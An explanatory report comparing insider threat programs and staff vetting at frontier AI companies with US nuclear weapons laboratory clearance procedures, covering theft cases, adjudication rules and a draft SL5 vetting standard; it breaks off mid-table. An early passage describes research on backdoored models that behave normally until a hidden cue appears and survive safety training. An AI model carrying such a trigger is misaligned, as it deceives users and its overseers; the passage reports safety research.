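# Personnel vetting and insider threat programs at frontier AI developers, compared with the US nuclear weapons laboratories

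## What an insider could do at an AI company, and why the weapons laboratories are the comparison

Personnel vetting is deciding whether to trust a person with access to something valuable or dangerous, both before granting access and for as long as the person keeps it. An insider threat program is an organization's ongoing effort to deter, detect and respond to harm by insiders, meaning anyone with authorized access, including employees, contractors and visitors. In practice, it is usually a small team that compares people's activity on computers and at locked doors with their personnel records. A 2011 presidential order requires US agencies that hold classified information to run such programs.

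The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are now building their own vetting and insider threat programs. OpenAI has hired from the FBI and the CIA, and Anthropic from the US intelligence community, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have vetted and watched their scientists for about eighty years, and much of what went right and wrong there is public.

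### What there is to take

Model weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model without the company's filters, logs or terms of use, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company cannot get a stolen copy back, and if the thief publishes the files, criminal groups can run and retrain the model on rented servers. An insider who wanted to sabotage the weights would more likely tamper with them than delete them, since companies keep backups. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained models that behaved normally until a particular cue appeared in the input, and ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. If an insider planted a similar behaviour, the company could unknowingly ship it to customers.

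Algorithmic insights, the research knowledge of how to build better models, are harder to protect than model weights. Weights are a set of files, and a company can set an alarm that goes off when anyone moves a lot of them. Insights are spread over source code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. A rival that already has the chips may need only the idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organization RAND, counts 44 ways to attack these insights, in nine categories, and concludes that computer security alone is insufficient to protect them. Engineers could do most of the work of protecting weights, so insights are the main reason personnel vetting matters to an AI company.

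Training code falls somewhere between the two. It includes the software that prepares data, runs the training and keeps thousands of chips working in step, and a competitor who obtained it would save months of engineering. It is also the natural place for sabotage, because a small unnoticed error can waste an expensive training run and a change to the data can alter what the model learns.

An insider can misuse an unreleased model without stealing it. Companies test models internally before they have finished adding the safeguards meant for the public, so an employee with access could use one to write attack software, for instance. Knowing that such a model exists is also valuable. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and news of a strong or disappointing new model can now move a stock price.

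The last item is the results of dangerous-capability tests, in which a company checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. An attacker who stole the results could learn which requests work, and an insider who falsified them could lead the company to release a dangerous model. Leaking the results is harder to judge than stealing or falsifying them, because the same document may contain instructions for misuse and proof that the company understated a risk. The public has a stronger claim to know something about these results than about any of the other assets.

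### Who the insiders are

A recruited spy works for a foreign state, for money or out of loyalty, and may stay in the job for years to keep their access. The technology industry has already had such a case. In the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, prosecutors accused Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo of passing users' private information to Saudi officials. The users included dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022.

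Employees who steal from a company before joining a rival usually have no government backing. They want a head start in the new job or think of the work as their own, and they tend to copy files in the weeks before resigning. Saboteurs want to do damage more than to copy files. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model.

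An employee can pass every check honestly and be coerced later, through a debt or through relatives who live under a hostile government. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join, as Constantin notes. Screening at hiring can do little about this, since there may be nothing to find yet.

Other insiders mean the company no harm, or believe they are preventing harm. A leaker gives journalists internal material out of principle or vanity, or to gain an advantage in an office dispute. A careless employee pastes source code into an outside service or reveals too much at a party. A person reporting wrongdoing takes documents to a lawyer, a regulator or a member of Congress, believing that the employer is breaking the law or putting people in danger. Since 2016, US trade secret law has given immunity to anyone who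 discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Releasing an unsafe model may not violate any law, and in that case the immunity does not help the person reporting it.

### Recent cases

The longest-running criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's systems and, prosecutors said, uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department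 of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for theft of trade secrets.

On 20 August 2026 a federal judge acquitted Ding on the espionage counts but left the theft convictions standing. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned his business network, so the executive branch has continued to treat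 the case as a foreign policy matter.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a civil suit. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned to join OpenAI, and alleged that Li had first copied confidential files about its Grok models. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from generative-AI work at OpenAI. xAI's complaint was about a competitor, and the remedy it wanted was to keep its information out of that competitor's hands.

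On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there for about two days. Meetings in the room often covered unreleased research, product plans and dealings with government, according to the complaint summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had employed since July 2025, near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

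The charge is illegal interception of conversations, and whether a state was behind it is in dispute. Prosecutors say the Saudi government booked one-way flights to Riyadh for Alfozan and his family for 12 October, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that on 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now". Tse was commenting on the evidence at a bail hearing, not ruling on whether spying took place. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke his release, and the court listed the request for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI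 Spy*. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that former OpenAI employees were unsurprised by the discovery, since staff had raised security concerns for years.

Some insiders are impostors from the start. In a passage quoted by Constantin, from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its November 2026 listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. North Korea is the best-documented source of such applicants in the wider economy. US prosecutors have brought a series of cases over North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American firms, largely to earn wages for the state. Impostors are the easiest insiders for pre-employment screening to catch, because there is a specific lie to find.

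These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often insiders steal from AI companies, because they include only those that someone noticed and then chose to take to court or disclose in a filing. A company may never discover that its secrets were stolen, or may prefer to settle the matter privately.

These cases show how badly a single label fits. A spy, a departing thief and a person gathering evidence of wrongdoing may all copy an unusual number of files, work odd hours, quarrel with management and talk to outsiders, and they look much the same on a monitoring screen. They differ in motive, which is the hardest thing to establish. The jury and the judge heard the same 11 days of evidence and disagreed about Ding's. His lawyer argued at trial that Google and the prosecutors were turning company rules into criminal law, and told jurors that being "a bad employee" is no crime, according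 to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury rejected that defence on the theft counts, but the distinction between breaking company rules and committing a crime is real, and a corporate security team has to draw it with less evidence and less time than a court has. The right response also differs, since a spy is a matter for the FBI, a careless engineer needs training, and a person reporting wrongdoing may be entitled to protection from the company that is investigating.

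### Clearances, need to know and the RAND scale

A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the weapons laboratories, calls it an access authorization and requires its Q clearance for the most sensitive nuclear weapons information. A cleared person must also have a need to know, meaning that their current work requires the particular information. For example, a Q-cleared metallurgist who studies how plutonium ages may not browse the design of a warhead that somebody else is working on. Organizations enforce this rule through compartmentalization, dividing secrets so that each person can reach only a part. Clearance is meant to lower the odds that a person turns out to be hostile, and need to know limits the damage when the clearance decision was wrong.

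RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* grades security on five levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic effort. SL3 should stop organized criminal groups and insiders acting without a major state behind them. SL4 is meant to withstand the routine operations of leading state hacking services, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A spy whom one of those states has placed on a company's payroll therefore belongs at SL5.

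Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a matching five-level scale for algorithmic insights. The third level adds formal classification, compartments and controls on insider risk. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation, though many are already routine at Los Alamos.

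### Why the weapons laboratories

Los Alamos opened in 1943 to build the first atomic bombs. Sandia, which grew out of it after the war, engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, and Livermore opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory. Private contractors run all three for DOE. Their staff are mostly civilian scientists who, much like the staff of an AI company, publish when they can, argue about their work and want to talk to colleagues. Intelligence agencies vet people at least as strictly but keep most of the results secret, whereas decades of hearings, trials and published rules show what the laboratories' vetting system caught and missed, and what it did to scientists who disagreed with the government about the weapons.

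The law is different, though. A clearance protects information that the state has classified. The Atomic Energy Act is unusually broad because it makes nuclear weapon design information secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government declassifies it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States can bring life imprisonment. The state also decides who may see it. Los Alamos can hire whom it likes, but DOE grants the Q clearance after a government investigation and can take it away, under published criteria.

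An AI company protects its own trade secrets and makes vetting decisions as an employer. No statute makes model weights secret, and a rival may lawfully work out the same technique independently. Information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others do not know it, and only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Besides protecting against spies, vetting and access controls therefore help the company prove in court that its measures were reasonable. Ding's lawyers contested this point, arguing that the documents were not trade secrets in the legal sense.

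An AI company vetting people as an employer has less information than the government and fewer obligations. It can buy a commercial background check, but it cannot search intelligence files for links to a foreign intelligence service. It must obey discrimination and privacy laws, but in most cases it does not have to give a rejected applicant reasons or a hearing. Some employees of AI companies hold security clearances because the companies sell to the Pentagon and other agencies. Those clearances cover access to the government's information and do not let the government decide who has access to the company's own models.

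A weapons designer who loses a Q clearance has little chance of staying in the profession, because the few employers in the field all require one. An engineer whom an AI company dismisses on suspicion can often find work at a competitor. This reduces the harm to someone wrongly suspected, but it also means that dismissal does not protect the company's algorithmic insights well, since the engineer takes whatever he remembers to the next employer.

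## How a weapons-laboratory clearance is decided

Suppose Lawrence Livermore offers a job to a chemist who would work on warhead components. Because the job requires a Q clearance, the laboratory has to request one from DOE; she cannot apply on her own. With rare exceptions, she must be a US citizen. Under its contract with DOE, the laboratory first checks her credit, degrees, references and past employers and gives her a drug test. An AI company could run the same checks, but the government carries out the steps that follow.

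### From the questionnaire to the grant

The chemist starts with Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. She lists where she has lived, studied and worked over the past ten years and names people who can confirm it. She also discloses her relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, unpaid taxes, arrests, drug use, and some kinds of treatment for drinking or mental illness. Knowingly giving a false answer is a felony.

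Agencies have used the same three vetting forms for over 30 years, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform. The council is introducing a single, simpler questionnaire, but agencies collected only a few hundred of these in the quarter that ended in June 2026, so the chemist will almost certainly fill in the SF-86.

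The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out most background investigations, and the FBI does some. According to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security* page, investigators check fingerprints, credit and other records, and interview people about the applicant's character, loyalty, homes, jobs and education. For a Q clearance, they also interview the applicant. DCSA is trying to hand some routine work to AI. An official described the aim as having software make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

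The Q clearance is roughly equivalent to the Pentagon's Top Secret, and the lower L clearance to Secret. The council reports that in the quarter to June 2026, DCSA took an average of 82 days to finish an initial investigation in the category that includes Top Secret. Without the slowest tenth of cases, which the government used to leave out, the average was 67 days, down from 157 in the summer of 2025.

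A defence contractor's employee seeking Top Secret clearance waits 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. Starting the case takes 20 of those days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. DOE makes its own clearance decisions. In early 2025 it took 239 days to re-check someone at the Top Secret level and 96 days to clear a new applicant at the Secret level, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). DOE's delays were much longer seven years earlier, at 385 days for a new Top Secret-level case and 551 for a re-check (ClearanceJobs, 2018).

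The government has paid somewhat more than $5,000 for a Top Secret-level investigation in recent years, but delay usually costs more. If an engineer costs an employer $300,000 a year and can do only half the job during an eight-month wait, the employer loses about $100,000. Agencies therefore let many people start early, after a quick check of the form, the fingerprints and the most revealing records. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates, from incomplete agency reports, that about 80% of federal workers going through vetting can start before the final decision.

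### The thirteen guidelines and the rule on doubt

The investigators send their report to DOE's personnel security staff, who decide the case by comparing the report with the Adjudicative Guidelines, the thirteen areas of concern that all US agencies apply. The Director of National Intelligence issued the current version in December 2016 as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4).

| Guideline | Typical concern |
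|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for sabotage, espionage, terrorism or overthrowing the government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that could expose the person to pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Acting for another country in ways that conflict with US interests |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Criminal or compulsive conduct, or conduct that invites blackmail |
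| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, above all lying during vetting |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns, unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving, binge drinking, drinking at work |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs, misused prescriptions |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability |
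| J. Criminal conduct | Crimes, whether or not anyone brought charges |
| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate mishandling of secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Work for foreign governments or firms that conflicts with the job |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorized access to computers or misuse of them |

Most of these concerns describe something that could make a person unreliable or open to pressure, such as a debt that a foreign service might offer to pay, and few are direct evidence of spying.

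Part 710 of DOE's regulations, as published in eCFR's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (as of July 2026), sets out how to apply the guidelines. DOE officials must consider the whole person, including both favourable and unfavourable facts. They consider how serious, frequent and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, whether they acted knowingly and willingly, and why they did it. They also consider whether the person has changed, whether anyone could use the conduct to coerce them, and whether it is likely to happen again.

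Good job performance counts for less in a clearance decision than applicants expect. ClearanceJobsBlog's *Security Clearance Denial* describes an employee of a DOE contractor who reported his own drunk-driving stop in August 2023. The charge never reached court, and people at work vouched for him, but their praise did not settle the concern about his drinking outside work.

Part 710 requires a favourable decision when there is no derogatory information about an applicant. If there is reliable derogatory information, "any doubt" about eligibility "shall be resolved in favor of the national security". An adjudicator who thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant's debts would lead her to sell secrets should therefore refuse the clearance, whereas a juror with a 10% doubt about a defendant's guilt should probably acquit.

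The individual has to remove any doubt about her eligibility, and DOE does not have to prove that she is dangerous. DOE can also rely on alleged criminal conduct without a conviction. According to ClearanceJobsBlog, adjudicators need only a reasonable belief that the conduct occurred. In one recent DOE case, a man lost his clearance after police charged him with sexual offences against a child, although the investigation consisted largely of conflicting accounts. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), holding that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials should err on the side of denial.

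The rule is strict only about problems that someone has found, so an adjudicator would have doubts about an honest chemist with a drinking problem but none about a recruited spy with paid-up taxes and a sober private life.

### Continuous vetting in place of periodic checks

A background investigation covers a person's life only up to the day it ends. For decades, the government repeated the investigation about every five years. Re-checks at DOE took 551 days in early 2018, so six and a half years could pass between one decision on a Top Secret-level clearance and the next. In the meantime, DOE relied on clearance holders to report their own arrests and debts, or on their colleagues to do so. A clearance holder who got into trouble in the second year and kept quiet might go unnoticed until the sixth year.

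Agencies have replaced most of these repeat investigations with continuous vetting. Computers check criminal, financial and other records and send an alert when something new appears. The cleared person still updates the questionnaire every five years. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026.

The alerts have created their own backlog. In one quarter of 2026, the number of pending DCSA investigations into them tripled from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the council's supplemental metrics. ClearanceJobs reports that companies employing cleared contractors, with about 984,000 people enrolled, complain that they have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. Some people with unresolved alerts are still working in trusted positions, and others cannot move to a new project until their cases are closed. In its progress report, the council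 rated its own work on managing risk "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. It expects to move cleared staff to the full version of it in fiscal year 2028.

With continuous vetting, DOE learns of an arrest or a bankruptcy sooner. It is much less likely to detect a cash payment from a foreign service, a threat to a relative abroad or a file copied by hand, because none of these appears in court or credit databases. Someone with reason to avoid attention can also avoid the debts and arrests that cause alerts.

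### When DOE contests a clearance

Suppose that three years after the chemist receives her clearance, an automated check finds a tax debt she never reported. The local director of security, who is in charge of security at her site, arranges an interview about the debt, called a consultation. The chemist may decline to answer, but DOE can then withdraw her clearance for lack of cooperation. Staff in certain sensitive positions must also take a polygraph test, whose accuracy is disputed, and can lose their clearance if they refuse.

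If her explanation satisfies the local director, the matter ends there. If not, the director recommends suspending her clearance to the manager, the senior federal official responsible, who has two working days to decide. The director can skip the interview and go straight to the manager when the threat is immediate or the information is very serious.

Suspension takes effect before anyone has heard the chemist's side in full. She loses access to classified material and needs an escort to enter secure areas. DOE notifies her employer and any other agency where she is known to hold a clearance, but tells her the reasons only in general terms. The manager has 10 days to propose a formal review, DOE's director of personnel security has 30 days to act on the proposal, and the manager has another 30 to deliver a detailed notification letter. She may wait 70 days, or longer if officials extend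 the deadlines, to learn the details of the case against her. An applicant whom DOE has never cleared goes through the same review.

The notification letter must explain what information created the doubt and why it matters, in as much detail as national security permits. The chemist has 20 days from receiving it to request a hearing. If she chooses not to have one, the manager decides based on the existing file. If she misses the deadline, she loses the right to a hearing, and the letter must warn her that her clearance will then be denied or revoked. A person facing felony charges must decide within the same 20 days whether to continue the review and answer every question while the prosecution is pending, or withdraw and lose the clearance until the charges are resolved.

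eCFR's *Administrative Review* sets out how the hearing works. It should begin within 60 days after DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals receives the request. The judge is a DOE lawyer who holds a Q clearance, and the hearing is closed to the public and often takes place by video. The chemist may bring a lawyer at her own expense, call and question witnesses, and submit documents. The lawyer representing DOE has to help bring out the facts in her favour as well as those against her. Formal rules of evidence do not apply, so the judge can admit second-hand statements that a criminal court might exclude.

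The clearance holder can see most of the evidence, but DOE may withhold classified records and the identity of a confidential informant, whom she then cannot cross-examine. Senior officials must first certify that revealing the source, or doing without the evidence, would substantially harm the country. She receives a summary as detailed as national security allows, and the judge must take her disadvantage into account. When DOE has used evidence of this kind, the Secretary of Energy may personally make the final decision to revoke the clearance, and the holder cannot appeal it.

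The judge must rule within 30 days of receiving the transcript and explain in writing how much weight each allegation deserves. The judge may not consider how much DOE's program would suffer without the person whose clearance is under review. An AI company is under no such rule when it decides whether to dismiss a researcher it cannot replace.

Either side can appeal the decision to a three-member panel at DOE headquarters, generally within 30 days. Only one member may come from the security field. The panel reviews only the existing record and has 45 days to issue a final decision. If the chemist loses, she can ask DOE to reconsider after a year, but only if she has a job offer that requires a clearance and either important new evidence or convincing proof that she has reformed. Few employers will hold a job open for that long. People who believe that DOE suspended them in retaliation for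 reporting wrongdoing can request a separate review, but the request does not pause the case.

Despite these protections, the process is not independent, because DOE employs the officials who bring the case, the judge who hears it and the panel that reviews it.

### A real case, and who wins

In October 2023, police arrested a man for driving while intoxicated and measured his blood alcohol level at .10, above the usual legal limit of .08. He admitted drinking before driving. The local security office sent him to a psychologist who advises DOE, and the psychologist reported in December. After a hearing, the judge refused the clearance under Guideline G on 21 June 2024 (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, *Summary of Decisions*, 2024).

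The short time available after the arrest probably hurt this person's case as much as the arrest itself. Under Guideline G, a person can overcome the concern by acknowledging the problem and showing a clear and established pattern of abstinence or responsible drinking. This person had at most eight months after the arrest to establish that pattern. A fast process shortens suspensions, but it also gives people who are recovering less time to demonstrate their recovery.

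Much of the evidence in such cases concerns recovery. In another alcohol case, heard in December 2025, the individual submitted 23 exhibits and called his Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor and his own psychologist as witnesses, while DOE submitted 11 exhibits and called its psychologist (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026). Tax problems are easier to fix. In January 2025 a judge granted a clearance to a man who had failed to file returns for 2017 through 2022 but had since filed them all, according to that month's *Summary of Decisions*.

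The office received 144 clearance cases in fiscal year 2023, up from 96 in 2017 (ClearanceJobs, *Department of Energy Security Clearance Denials and Appeals 2017 Stats*, 2018). Its judges took an average of ten days to decide after receiving a transcript (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2024), and most cases came from laboratories in New Mexico, California and Tennessee. *Administrative Judge Decision* (Rahimzadeh, 2026) concerns a case that the office received in September 2025 and numbered 196 in that year's series, so the caseload has probably grown since 2023.

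Most clearance holders never reach a hearing. About 90,000 people hold DOE clearances, according to ClearanceJobs, so even 200 cases a year would be about one for every 450 holders.

The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes the outcomes in a weekly list, *Summary of Decisions* (2026). Individuals won eight (32%) of 25 decisions from ten of these lists. The lists cover the weeks beginning 8 and 15 December 2025, and 9, 16 and 23 February, 11 May, 22 and 29 June, and 13 and 27 July 2026. With so few cases, the underlying share could be from about 15% to 54%, even if those weeks were typical. The figure also excludes people whose problems DOE resolved at the interview and people who gave up before a hearing.

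Alcohol came up in nine of the 25 decisions, money in eight and personal conduct in eight (a case can raise more than one concern). Individuals won six of the nine alcohol cases. They won none of the eight that involved personal conduct, the guideline that covers dishonesty. They also lost all four cases about psychological conditions and all three about drugs. The sample is small, but the results fit how the guidelines work. A person can bring witnesses to show that they have stopped drinking, but someone who has lied to investigators has to persuade the judge that they are now telling the truth.

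None of the 25 decisions involved allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference or the handling of protected information, the guidelines closest to espionage. DOE may be settling such concerns earlier, when it first decides whom to clear. Still, the contested cases overwhelmingly involve people with ordinary troubles who mean the country no harm. Hearings for defence contractors follow the same guidelines, but the emphasis differs: money problems outnumbered all other issues combined among 627 published appeals, according to Hakamaa, a former background investigator.

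DOE's emphasis on alcohol may owe something to the tests it gives the people who work closest to its weapons.

### The Human Reliability Program

Anyone who assembles warheads, guards or transports plutonium, or could otherwise get hold of a weapon or a large amount of nuclear material needs both a Q clearance and a certification under the Human Reliability Program, which DOE runs under Part 712 of its regulations. The clearance rules in Part 710 are mainly about whether a person can be trusted with secrets, while Part 712 also covers whether they are fit to do dangerous work that day, since a loyal technician who is drunk or severely depressed could still cause an accident.

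DOE certifies people for no more than a year at a time. Each year a physician examines them and reviews their medicines, and a psychologist interviews them. They take a written psychological test when they join and every third year afterwards. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. Their supervisor, management and DOE security staff each review them separately. Members must report worrying changes in their own health and in their colleagues' behaviour. A supervisor who has reason to doubt someone's reliability must take them off the work immediately while others investigate.

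A member who loses certification can ask for a hearing before the same office, but the standard is much harder to meet. Under eCFR's *Office of Hearings and Appeals*, the member must show that the decision was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify restoring the certification. The judge must resolve any doubt against the member and ignore any evidence of reform since the manager's decision. This excludes later evidence of the kind that wins alcohol cases under Part 710, such as a sponsor, treatment records and months of sobriety.

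Certification is the stricter test, but losing it has milder consequences than losing a clearance. Someone who loses certification may keep the Q clearance and move to work that does not involve weapons or nuclear material. The two decisions can still affect each other, because the same facts may raise a concern under the Adjudicative Guidelines. ClearanceJobsBlog describes the program alongside the case of a DOE contractor's employee who lost the clearance itself over alcohol.

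## How AI companies screen their staff

When an engineer applies to work with model weights at an AI company, the company chooses what to check and how to interpret the results. The officials who would judge a chemist at Livermore have no role. AI companies publish very little about how they vet staff, although they publish long reports on how they test their models.

### What the companies have disclosed

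In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary promises to the White House. One was to protect unreleased model weights, partly through a "robust insider threat detection program" and partly by limiting access to staff whose jobs required it. Nine more companies signed over the following year, but xAI did not.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that signed the commitments on 30 yes-or-no questions, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. On insider threat detection, Anthropic was the only company to earn the point with evidence. It had referred to an insider risk program in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. OpenAI had the highest overall score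 but got zero on this question, as did Google, Meta and Microsoft. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, got the point by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models.

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence of a program, so a company that scored zero may still have one. Google scored zero because it had published nothing that tied insider threat detection to Gemini, its main family of models. Meta had announced plans for a program but had not shown that it had built one. The scoring also required judgement, and two researchers working separately agreed on 76% of all the marks before the team discussed the rest. Some companies may have said nothing about their programs to avoid helping a thief, though Anthropic revealed little by confirming that its program existed.

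The companies were more willing to describe their software. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all earned points for limiting access to model weights, and OpenAI had described AccessManager, its internal service for controlling staff access to sensitive resources.

More recent documents are more open about the threat from insiders, but not about how companies screen staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" of its ASL-3 security standard, and that stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that its safeguards must withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside. Google DeepMind's position in 2025 was weaker. It planned only SL2 protection, which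 does not stop insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). DeepMind has since revised its framework.

In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns investors about insiders but does not describe its checks on staff. The press reported that companies were hiring former intelligence staff. xAI's lawsuit against Li does not describe how the company hires.

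From that, an applicant or a regulator cannot learn which jobs require a background check, how far back the check goes, or what would disqualify someone. In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues urged companies to report a summary of their background checks for high-risk roles, the number of people flagged, and the number with each kind of access. They wanted companies to send this material to regulators in confidence, because a public account could show a spy what to avoid. They acknowledged that their recommendations on insider threats went beyond current practice.

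California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, but set no minimum standard for measures such as staff vetting. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to protecting against insider threats and to describing all their security measures to the European AI Office, which may therefore learn more about their vetting than the public does.

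In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. The speaker also said that no company publicly states its level.

### A private version of the clearance

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest private design for vetting. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although being thanked does not imply endorsement. The March 2026 text is a first draft (version 0.1). The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 protection in place within six months of deciding to.

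Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the access the job gives, and reviews the assignments every year. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians who handle model weights in isolated compartments. A separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025, defines the levels in detail and sets out the vetting procedures and the criteria for judging the results.

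Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a long personal disclosure modelled on the government questionnaire, and the company checks it against sources a private firm can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the person and their references about the person's character and reliability. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and whenever someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern.

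Staff have more obligations at higher levels. Everyone signs a confidentiality agreement and acknowledges that the company monitors them. Staff at SenL-3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel. Custodians at SenL-5 accept special handling rules and restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only custodians may enter the rooms housing the SL5 network without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

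The private scheme requires much more frequent rescreening than the government's. Over five years, a custodian would be rescreened four times and an office worker at SenL-1 three times. A defence contractor's cleared employee submits one updated questionnaire in that time, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). These counts somewhat overstate the difference, because the government also checks the employee's records continuously.

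Asking every employee for a Private SF-86 also gives hackers a new target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the background investigation records of 21.5 million people. Those files listed relatives, debts and past drug use, which a foreign intelligence service could use to choose whom to approach. An AI company that collected similar files on thousands of staff, including those with no access to its models, would have to protect them as carefully as its model weights.

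The six-month target is also hard to meet. A contractor's employee waits about eight months for Top Secret clearance, and a company starting from nothing would have to recruit, interview and check enough custodians to keep two on duty around the clock. To be able to move to SL5 in time, it would need to begin vetting well before deciding to do so. The draft allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other controls, but that weakens screening just when the company has decided it faces the most capable spies.

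Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list as an open question whether it can ever be enough for SL5. They also have not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later text available as an unofficial preview, no longer mentions the Private SF-86 and offers two routes. One is a partnership in which the government investigates and judges the staff, which would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. The other is the SenL system, which companies could run alone. The preview is still numbered 0.1, so the task force may change it again.

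The table sets the two private arrangements beside the Q clearance.

| | Q clearance | Ordinary AI company | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of information | Government, court and credit records, fingerprints, interviews | Commercial background checks, references, anything public | Private SF-86 and lawful private sources, with interviews at the top two levels |
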